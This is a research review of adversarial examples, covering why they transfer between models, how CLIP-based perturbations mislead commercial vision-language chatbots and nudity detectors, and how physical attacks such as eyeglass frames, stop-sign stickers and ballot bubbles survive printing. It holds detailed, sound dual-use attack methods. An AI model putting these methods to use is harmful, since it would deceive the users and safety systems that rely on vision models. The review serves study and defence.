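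Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not come from shared features. He searched for perturbations that made one network choose the target class while ten other networks kept choosing the correct one. These succeeded 98.6% of the time on the attacked network but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new classifier got 2.5% of normal pictures right, against 23.7% with ordinary PGD. He also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it, although a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9.

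Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they had never claimed that features explain every adversarial example. They also pointed out that a new model learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. Nakkiran's experiment therefore refutes a literal reading of the paper's title but strengthens its account of transfer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how general non-robust features are. They trained networks on pictures containing mainly these features, using four methods. Three of the methods need no labels; in one, for example, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on normal CIFAR-10 pictures. Under the worst of the four methods, networks trained on non-robust features kept 31% of the accuracy,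 while those trained on robust features kept 79%. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The patterns that models share thus depend on how they learn as well as on their data, so attacks should transfer better from a surrogate trained like the target.

### Features that share dimensions

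More recent explanations concern how networks store features. A layer with 100 dimensions can represent more than 100 features if their directions are not all at right angles, which is called superposition. This causes interference: activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. Suppose the feature "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the reading for "cat", which is harmless, but raising all 50 by that amount adds 0.5. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many at once, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that does.

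In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explained the transfer of attacks between models by similarities in how the models arrange their features. They proved that the best attack on a linear model depends only on the angles between its features, so two models with the same angles share the same best attack. They then trained small networks on artificial data from different random starting weights. With independent inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. The researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts on networks with enough dimensions to keep every feature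 separate.

Image classifiers trained from different initializations also developed similar interference patterns, but the transfer rates were measured only on the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They also examined ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into separate features. PGD raised the average number of active features near the output from 126 to 351, while FGSM barely changed it. These results fit the theory,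 but Gorton and Lewis could not alter superposition directly in a full-sized network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes. Their experiments also did not test whether attacks transfer between models.

Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations. A pattern can be fragile because of how the network stores it, and correlations in the data can lead many networks to store it the same way.

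### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, usually has a vision encoder that turns the picture into vectors and a language model that writes the answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, find that attacks mainly target the encoder. The common surrogates are versions of CLIP, a family of public models that give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Many vision-language models contain a CLIP encoder, though companies rarely disclose what their products use.

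Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, deliberately used old techniques. They ran PGD for 15,000 steps on an ensemble of CLIP models, looking for the picture x that maximises

Σ cos(f(x), f(target))

over the encoders f, while no pixel moves by more than 8/255. The target can be another photograph or a piece of text. They altered eight photographs of historical events, including the Moon landing, to match the text "fake news", and asked six commercial models five times whether each photograph was real. In a second test, they altered portraits of ten celebrities to match one another, making 90 pairs. Two commercial nudity detectors also classified their 100 altered explicit pictures as neutral.

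*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) and *SGHA-Attack* (2026) tested older models. The table lists their results alongside those of Zhang and colleagues and of Jia and colleagues, who used 1,000 image pairs and five surrogates.

| Source | Models | Budget | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; GPT-4; GPT-4o | 16/255 | The attacker's target | 80%; 64%; 54% |
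| *SGHA-Attack* | Claude 3.5 | 8/255 | Model fooled; attacker's target | 67%; 26% |
| Zhang and colleagues, events | Claude Opus 4.6; Qwen 3.6 Plus; GPT 5.4; Llama 4 Maverick; Grok 4.2; Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 8/255 | Model calls a real event fake | 37.5%; 47.5%; 67.5%; 67.5%; 97.5%; 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues, celebrities | Gemini 3.1 Pro; Llama 4 Maverick; Qwen 3.6 Plus; Grok 4.2 | 8/255 | Model names the chosen wrong person | 22%; 36%; 49%; 54% |
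| Jia and colleagues | Three GPT-5.6 models; Claude Opus 5; Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16/255 | Answer steered towards the target picture | 66.7% on average |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the test conditions differ. The first two report 80% and 26% targeted success against Claude 3.5, but the 80% comes from a different test with twice the budget. The definition of success matters as much. In the celebrity test, the four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, far more often than they named the person the attacker had chosen. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) checks GPT-4o's answers for keywords that describe the target picture. On overhead photographs, its attack scores 83% by the loosest of three thresholds and 24% by the strictest. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of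 Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model answers "No" when asked whether the picture shows its true subject, which is easier to achieve than a particular wrong description.

Pictures with prominent text resist the attack, probably because the models read the words. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255 to make several models say that an acne drug that causes birth defects is safe in pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised the box and gave the correct warning. The celebrity test excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 because they refuse to identify people.

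These rates can understate the danger from a patient attacker, who can test pictures privately and publish only one that works. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, five attempts would give a 71% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the gain could be smaller. An update to the service may also stop a picture from working, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) notes that such updates can change measured results. The attacks also work outside programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog through their ordinary websites.

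### What phishers do instead

The phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite is one of the few to examine attackers outside the laboratory. These attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and apparently used no gradients. Adversarial examples made up about 2% of the samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, but this is not an estimate of how common evasion is. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labelled it harmless and the page would never have entered the sample. The study could therefore have missed the most successful attacks, whatever method produced them.

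Still, the phishers' choice makes sense because a phishing page only has to look genuine to a hurried visitor, who may not mind a blurred logo, and the phisher can try another version within minutes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple tricks often work as well as computed perturbations. They argue that the situation is different when someone asks a vision-language chatbot whether a photograph is real, because visible tampering would make that person suspicious. The attacker then has a reason to keep the change faint and can compute it using gradients from public CLIP models.

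## What printing and photographing do to a perturbation

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker sends the model an image file. Someone who wants to fool a security camera or a ballot scanner usually has to put the altered picture where the device will capture it instead. The model then receives new pixels, which depend on the printer, the light, the lens, the sensor and the camera's software. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether perturbations survive this process. Many did, but the most effective attack on image files became the least effective after printing and photographing.

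### From file to paper

Ink cannot reproduce every colour in an image file, so a printer replaces the colours outside its range with ones at the edge of it. Two slightly different bright reds may then print as the same colour, which erases any perturbation that consisted of the difference between them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the range of one printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4, on a scale where 1 is about the smallest difference people notice. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average. Attackers can plan for this by restricting a pattern to the measured colours from the start. When Shrestha and colleagues did so, their attack became more effective against some models and less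 effective against others.

A laser printer has no grey toner, so it imitates grey with black dots. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned at 200 pixels per inch. Each scanned pixel covered 6 × 6 = 36 dots, which allows at most 37 shades, about 7 brightness levels apart. A perturbation of 4 levels equals roughly half a dot, so the printer can only approximate it by adding a dot in some pixels and not in others. The scans were also darker and noisier than the files, and this alone reduced the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pictures from over 99% to under 90%.

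Paper also never shows pure white or pure black, so printing shrinks the range between them and the perturbation with it. Glare on glossy paper can hide part of the picture.

### From paper to pixels

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, simulated most of the remaining distortions in order to hide web links in photographs that a phone could read after printing. The main ones are:

- Lighting and viewing angle: shadows darken parts of the picture, and a tilted camera turns a square into an irregular four-sided shape.
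- Blur: poor focus and camera shake spread each point on the paper over several pixels, which mixes neighbouring colours.
- Sensor noise: each reading contains a random error. Most colour sensors also measure only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from the pixels around it.
- Colour processing: the camera adjusts exposure, white balance and colour. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* sent the same altered sensor data through different image processors, and each one produced a different perturbation in the finished picture.
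- Compression: JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each, usually most coarsely for the finest waves. If amounts are rounded to the nearest 10, a perturbation that raises one from 20 to 23 has no effect.
- Cropping and resizing: software straightens the picture and fits it to the model's input size, computing each new pixel from several old ones.

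Sensor noise can be much larger than a typical perturbation. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 75 brightness levels. Such random changes seldom cancel a perturbation, because few of them line up with the gradient, but they do move the picture away from the exact pixel values for which the attacker computed the perturbation.

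Biton and colleagues also report that 99% of pixels differed between digital attack patterns and their printed versions, even with a $35,000 printer. That figure is a poor measure of how much printing changes a pattern, since most pixels differ even between two photographs of the same scene.

### Why fine patterns suffer most

Blur, resizing and distance all replace a pixel with an average of its surroundings. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers the next by 8, their average is unchanged, but if it raises a whole region by 8, most of the region stays 8 levels brighter after averaging. Both perturbations have a max norm of 8, and nothing in an attack algorithm that works on image files favors the second.

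For a Gaussian blur, the usual model of poor focus, the loss has a simple formula. If the blur has a standard deviation of σ pixels, it multiplies the strength of a wave pattern that repeats every p pixels by

exp(−2π²σ² / p²).

Tancik and colleagues simulated poor focus with σ between 1 and 3 pixels. The table shows how much of a pattern remains at each end of that range.

| Pattern repeats every | Remaining with σ = 1 | Remaining with σ = 3 |
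|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | Almost nothing |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 6% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 84% |

Distance has a similar effect. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal for vehicle roofs, 2 metres wide, with a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells. Each pixel in their aerial pictures covered 5.6 centimetres of the roof, so it averaged the colours of about 7 by 7 cells.

Ordinary attacks seem to concentrate their perturbations in medium and fine patterns, according to earlier studies cited in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. But attacks can also succeed with broad patterns alone. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks on a vision-language model succeeded on 79% of the pictures when restricted to broad patterns, compared with 82% when restricted to fine ones.

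A faint pattern can also survive if its designer allows for the losses. Tancik and colleagues trained one network to hide a 100-bit message in a picture and another to read it, with simulated distortions in between. Across 1,890 photographs, covering 18 combinations of a printer or screen with a camera, the second network read 98.7% of the bits correctly. It had the advantage of being trained to find the pattern, whereas an attacker has to fool a network that already exists.

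### The 2016 photo experiment

Kurakin and colleagues made no attempt to help their perturbations survive. They attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely-class method, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The procedure was as follows:

1. Print pairs of unaltered and adversarial pictures on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet.
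2. Photograph the sheet by hand with a Nexus 5x phone.
3. Use software to find the four QR codes, straighten the photograph and crop out each picture. If the software missed a code, discard the whole photograph. This usually cost 3% to 6% of the pictures.
4. Run Inception v3 on the cropped pictures and on the original files.

They did this with 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack and budget, then repeated it with 102 pictures chosen because the attack had already worked on the digital file. The network had classified the unaltered version of each of these pictures correctly, but had given the altered version a wrong label with at least 80% confidence and left the correct class out of its top five.

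To measure the damage, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Take all the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The destruction rate is the share of these that it classifies correctly again after a transformation, such as printing and photographing:

d = (number right, then wrong, then right again) / (number right, then wrong).

For FGSM with a budget of 16 and selected pictures, the published percentages correspond to 99 usable pictures. The attack succeeded on all 99 as digital files, but the network classified 5 of them correctly once they were photographed, so d = 5/99 = 5.1%. For the least-likely-class method, the percentages correspond to d = 84/96 = 87.5%.

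| Attack | Pictures | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | Selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | Selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class | Selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

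At a perturbation budget of 16, the least-likely-class method was a much stronger attack than FGSM on digital image files. Inception v3 correctly classified 1.0% of the randomly chosen images attacked with the least-likely-class method, compared with 36.3% for FGSM. But printing and photographing the images undid 72.2% of the least-likely-class method's successful attacks and only 12.5% of FGSM's. In the photographs, the network correctly classified 60.0% of the least-likely-class images and 36.4% of the FGSM images.

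Accuracy on the unaltered pictures also fell, to 71.1% in the least-likely-class photographs and 79.8% in the FGSM ones, so the attacks themselves lowered accuracy by about 11 and 43 percentage points respectively. The destruction rate counts every picture that stays misclassified as a surviving attack, although printing and photographing cause some mistakes on their own. In the selected FGSM group, the network misclassified 18% of the unaltered pictures after they were printed and photographed, so the attack probably survived somewhat less often than the 5.1% destruction rate suggests.

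### Why the stronger attack did worse on paper

Unlike FGSM, which moves almost every pixel by the full budget at once, the iterative methods adjust the image gradually. They can therefore find combinations of small changes that depend on the exact values of the other pixels, and they change some pixels by much less than the budget allows. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photographing easily break these combinations. Perturbations that fit a surrogate too closely fail on other models in the same way, since adding a printer and camera in effect turns Inception v3 into a different model.

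This would also explain why selecting pictures with very confident wrong answers had opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. With iterative attacks, it favours the pictures whose pixels were tuned most finely, and more of these failed when printed. FGSM takes only one step and cannot fine-tune the pixels, so a confident wrong answer probably means that the picture has gone far past the decision boundary, which leaves some room for distortion.

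Repeated steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the basic iterative method took as many steps as the least-likely-class method, and its perturbations survived printing and photographing better. Making a model assign a picture to the least likely of 1,000 classes probably takes a more exact combination of changes than making it choose any wrong class.

The experiment was small. For selected pictures at a budget of 16, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 11% for FGSM and from 79% to 93% for the least-likely-class method. That is enough to establish a difference between the attacks, but not between FGSM's 12.5% and 5.1%, which are each based on a handful of pictures. Kurakin and colleagues used one printer and one phone, and photographed every page in normal indoor light with the camera pointing roughly straight at it. All the measurements came from one network, whose weights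 the attacker knew. As a demonstration, the researchers also showed several printed pictures to a phone app that used a different model, and the app misclassified some of the altered ones.

### Testing the distortions separately

Kurakin and colleagues next applied one distortion at a time to the image files, using 1,000 pictures and a budget of 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did more damage, destroying up to 80% to 90% of the examples made with iterative methods. FGSM was again the most durable attack, and no distortion destroyed every adversarial example.

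Brightness and contrast matter little because they treat the picture and the perturbation alike. If contrast multiplies every pixel by m and brightness adds b, an altered picture x + δ becomes

m(x + δ) + b = (mx + b) + mδ.

This is the adjusted picture plus the same perturbation, scaled by m. Unless values get clipped at black or white, the pattern remains intact.

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in *Dithering Defense*, using a more recent vision model, DINOv2, and a budget of 3/255. PGD reduced the model's accuracy from 94.9% to zero. Converting the altered pictures to greyscale restored accuracy to only 6.6%, JPEG compression to 52.7% and blur to 88.6%. They also tried dithering, which imitates intermediate shades with dots, much as a printer does. Dithering to two levels per colour and then blurring gave 88.3%, almost the same as blur alone. If this carries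 over to paper, the lens may remove more of a PGD perturbation than the printer's dots do. However, these tests were digital, and the blur was strong (a standard deviation of 3 pixels).

### Later measurements on paper

Mahmood and colleagues tested whether a dishonest printing company could print ballot bubbles that look empty to voters but that a scanner reads as marked. They trained six classifiers and attacked them with Auto-PGD on 500 empty bubbles. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, which they judged invisible on paper, all six classifiers misread every image file. After the bubbles were printed and scanned, a linear classifier still misread all of them, and one vision transformer misread 86%. A second transformer misread 16% and a ResNet 4%, while the other two networks made no mistakes.

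An attack's success on image files did not predict its success on paper. The second transformer and the ResNet were the easiest to fool digitally, with nearly every attack succeeding at a budget of only 4/255. Part of the recovery on paper may have come from a denoising network that Mahmood and colleagues placed before each classifier, because they had not designed the attack to get past it. Even a low success rate could matter in a close election, since the printing company could put one successful image on every ballot.

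Larger and more visible patterns also lose strength when printed and photographed. Biton and colleagues tested patches, which are adversarial patterns confined to one area, on two object detectors. Adding the patches to the image files lowered the detectors' average confidence in the real object from 0.97 to 0.66, but photographing printed patches lowered it only to 0.90. Shrestha and colleagues had no successes with printed decals on toy vehicles, but their test was too small to show that the decals did worse than in simulation. The true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%, and their simulations had predicted 12.1%.

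Printing and scanning can remove faint traces that nobody designed as an attack. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) tested eight programs that detect face photographs that blend two people. All eight made more errors after printing and scanning. The study links the extra errors of one program, which relies on fine patterns, to the printer's dots and the scanner's filtering.

### Stop signs at different distances

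A camera on a car records a sign from many distances, but Kurakin and colleagues had photographed each sheet from one position. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether perturbed stop signs would still fool a detector as the distance changed. They attacked YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, with a budget of 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, so that too small a perturbation could not explain a failure. They printed 100 signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they judged equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

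At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference. The destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. The iterative perturbations for YOLO had fine patterns that the camera could not resolve from further away.

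Greater distance did not always help the model. Lu and colleagues also altered signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, and those perturbations had coarser patterns. They then tested the printed signs on YOLO. At 0.5 metres, it detected 47% of the signs altered with FGSM and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered ones. The test used only 30 signs, but it suggests that a perturbation works best at a particular distance, which depends on how coarse its pattern is.

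Lu and colleagues then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It once labelled a sign as a sports ball, in two frames. They attributed this to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. A car could therefore ignore brief mistakes by taking a majority vote over many frames.

Lu and colleagues' evidence was weaker than their paper's title suggests. YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. They also acknowledged that their attack needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to recognising a stop sign. Most importantly, they tested perturbations computed for a single view. They asked whether anyone could make one that worked from most distances and angles, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little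 practical impact". Other researchers soon made such perturbations by optimising them over many simulated views.

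## Designing perturbations that survive the camera

On 17 July 2017, about a week after Lu and colleagues' paper, Athalye (2017) answered their question in *Robust adversarial inputs* with a picture of a cat that fooled Inception v3 at many scales and rotations. Ordinary adversarial pictures did prove fragile. After a standard attack made the network label the cat a desktop computer, enlarging the picture by 0.2%, or about 0.6 of a pixel across the network's 299-pixel-wide input, was enough to bring back the label "tabby cat". To make the durable version, Athalye took the usual small gradient steps but computed them over many randomly transformed copies of the picture.

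### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation (EOT), after the statistical term for an average. In a targeted attack with EOT, the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

E[log P(target | t(x′))], subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x is the original picture, t is a transformation such as a rotation, and E is the average over a chosen distribution T of transformations. The procedure has six steps:

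1. Choose T, for example rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scales from 0.9 to 1.4 and a little random noise.
2. Draw several transformations from T at random.
3. Apply each one to the current x′, run the model and compute the log probability of the target class.
4. Backpropagate each result through the model and then through the transformation, to reach the pixels of x′.
5. Average the gradients, move x′ a small step in that direction and project it back into the budget.
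6. Return to step 2 and draw new transformations.

Step 4 is possible because most of these transformations are differentiable. A rotation, for example, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so backpropagation passes the gradient to the old pixels in proportion to those weights. Step 5 is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

The logarithm penalises perturbations that fail badly in some views. Suppose one perturbation gives the target class a probability of 99% in one view and 1% in another, while a second gives it 50% in both. The average probability is 50% either way, but the average log probability is −2.31 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so the attacker prefers the second.

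Drawing new transformations at every step also matters. Athalye and Sutskever tried to make Inception v3 label the cat an oil filter at every zoom level from 1 to 5, with a budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. Plain PGD worked only at a zoom of 1. Optimising for zooms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produced a picture that worked at those five levels but not between them. Drawing random zooms at each step produced one that worked over the whole range.

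### A small case with three views

Suppose an object covers three pixels in a row, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A linear classifier computes the target's score from five positions in a row, with weights −1, 3, −1, 3 and −1. If the camera points straight at the object, the object covers the middle three positions, which have weights 3, −1 and 3. If the camera shifts by one pixel in either direction, the object covers positions with weights −1, 3 and −1.

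For the centred view alone, the weights are 3, −1 and 3, so the best change brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the second. Averaged over the three views, the weights are 1/3, 5/3 and 1/3, so the best change brightens all three pixels. The table shows how much each change adds to the target's score.

| Change to the pixels | Centred | Shifted left | Shifted right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
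| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.23 |

The alternating pattern works better than the even one in the centred view, but it works against the attack when the camera moves by a single pixel. The even pattern helps in every view, and because it is coarser, it would also lose less to blur.

The same example shows why a wider range of views requires a larger perturbation. Suppose the target's score has to rise by 0.3 to change the answer. For the centred view alone, changing each pixel by 0.043 in the alternating pattern is enough. To succeed in all three views, the attacker has to change at least one pixel by 0.15, for instance by adding 0.075, 0.15 and 0.075. Each extra view adds another condition on the same pixels, which can only reduce the number of small perturbations that work. In the extreme case, if a transformation replaced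 every pixel with a random value, no perturbation could survive it.

### From simulation to a printed turtle

A longer version of the paper, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on the difference between the altered and original pictures after transformation. They attacked 1,000 pictures, using the rotations and scales in step 1 above along with shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of a picture's randomly transformed versions.

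They then attacked three-dimensional models by altering the texture, the flat picture that a graphics program wraps around an object's surface. For any camera position, the program computes which part of the texture supplies each pixel of the rendered view, so the gradient can pass back to the texture. Across 200 simulated objects, seen from any angle against plain backgrounds of random colour, the average success rate was 83.4%. These objects generally needed larger perturbations than flat pictures did.

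To make a real object, they added a rough model of lighting, camera and printer. It multiplied the brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, and each colour channel by another between 0.7 and 1.3. The colours from their 3D printer were visibly wrong, but they had designed the texture to tolerate such errors. Inception v3 labelled the printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. After "rifle", the most common labels were "revolver" and "holster".

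The turtle shows that one perturbation can work from many sides and in very different lighting. But it is a single small object, and the attackers knew the classifier's weights. The researchers chose the viewpoints by walking around it, so the 82% figure is not an estimate for randomly chosen views.

The simulated rates have a different limitation, because the attackers tested on transformations from the same ranges they had optimised for. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which studied networks that label every pixel of a scene, found that adversarial examples made for one kind of transformation often became less effective under another. An attack optimised without an important effect, such as motion blur, may therefore fail outdoors.

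### Eyeglass frames and printable colours

Athalye and colleagues treated the printer's errors as another random transformation. An attacker can also steer the optimisation away from patterns that a printer or camera would spoil. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had done this in 2016 in *Accessorize to a Crime*, which used printed eyeglass frames to fool face-recognition systems.

At first they altered whole faces in image files. The attack always succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, and nobody could repaint a face that precisely anyway. They therefore restricted the changes to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours there change freely. To impersonate a chosen person, they searched for the pattern r that minimises

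Σ loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r).

The sum runs over photographs of the wearer, so the pattern has to work for slightly different poses. At each step, the program also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip. This resembles EOT with a narrow range of transformations. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms.

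TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²).

This term is zero for a single flat colour and high for a fine checkerboard. Minimising it produces smooth patches of colour, which a camera records more accurately and which look more like the design of real glasses.

NPS is the non-printability score. For a pixel with colour c, it is the product of the distances between c and every colour p in a set P of printable colours:

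NPS(c) = Π |c − p|, for all p in P.

If c is printable, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. The pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours they measured to 30. They also recorded how the printer changed each colour, and requested whichever colour would print closest to the one they wanted.

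The product can rank colours oddly. Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. Mid-grey (0.5) scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while white (1.0) scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, although white is closer to a printable grey. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a version that uses only the squared distance to the nearest printable colour, which is 0.09 for mid-grey and 0.04 for white.

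Shrestha and colleagues wrote that earlier work had used a fixed palette instead of measuring the printer, but this is not true of the eyeglass study. Shrestha's team also compared palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness and the same vividness, but different hues. After they subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size, the success rate ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%, so the hues a printer offers can make a large difference to an attack.

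Three of the eyeglass researchers wore the frames, whose fronts cost about 22 cents each to print. They tested the frames on two networks, which they built by taking a public face-recognition network and training new final layers to recognise 10 people in one case and 143 in the other. In five of the six tests where the wearer tried to avoid recognition, the network failed to identify them in at least 97% of the photographs. In the sixth, the normal frames never worked, but larger ones covering 10% of the picture worked 80% of the time.

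Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Two of the six attempts succeeded in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. A system that rejects low-confidence matches would have stopped the two weakest attempts and reduced the 88% rates to 48% and 75%, but the two strongest would still have succeeded every time. The conditions favoured the attackers, as the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression.

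Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned only its three best matches with scores. They impersonated all four chosen targets with an average of 25 to 134 queries, but they added the glasses to image files instead of wearing them. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later trained a neural network to generate the frames, which made them more robust and less conspicuous.

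### Stickers on a stop sign

A road sign is harder to attack than a face at a fixed distance, because a car sees it from far away and then from close up, in whatever light there is. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for this situation with a method they called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It minimises

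λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target)].

The mask M is a grid with ones where the stickers may go and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the perturbation δ by M removes every change outside the stickers, including changes to the background, which an attacker cannot control. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second is the non-printability score. The third is the average loss for the target class over pictures xᵢ of the sign, where Tᵢ moves the stickers to match the sign's position in each picture.

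To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised its L1 norm. This penalty favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many, so the remaining changes showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then drew a mask resembling graffiti over those places and optimised the colours again with an L2 penalty.

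RP2 differs from EOT mainly in how it gets its views of the target. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs of signs at various distances, angles and lighting conditions, along with synthetic changes, because they thought simulation alone could miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that collecting many photographs for every attack is laborious, and that the method doesn't obviously extend to three-dimensional objects. Real photographs suit an attacker who has one standard flat target, such as a stop sign, and can photograph it as often as necessary.

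Eykholt and colleagues built the two classifiers they attacked. One recognised 17 kinds of American road sign and was 91% accurate on its test set. The other used a German dataset, in which they replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and was 95.7% accurate. In the lab tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they drove towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, filmed it with a phone and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier labelled the sign as their target, a speed limit sign.

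| Perturbation | Classifier | Lab images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a printed poster of the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers had recognised the unaltered stop sign reliably, so the stickers caused the errors. The attack's success rate was 84.8%, so a majority vote over frames, which Lu and colleagues had suggested as a safeguard, would also have misclassified the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

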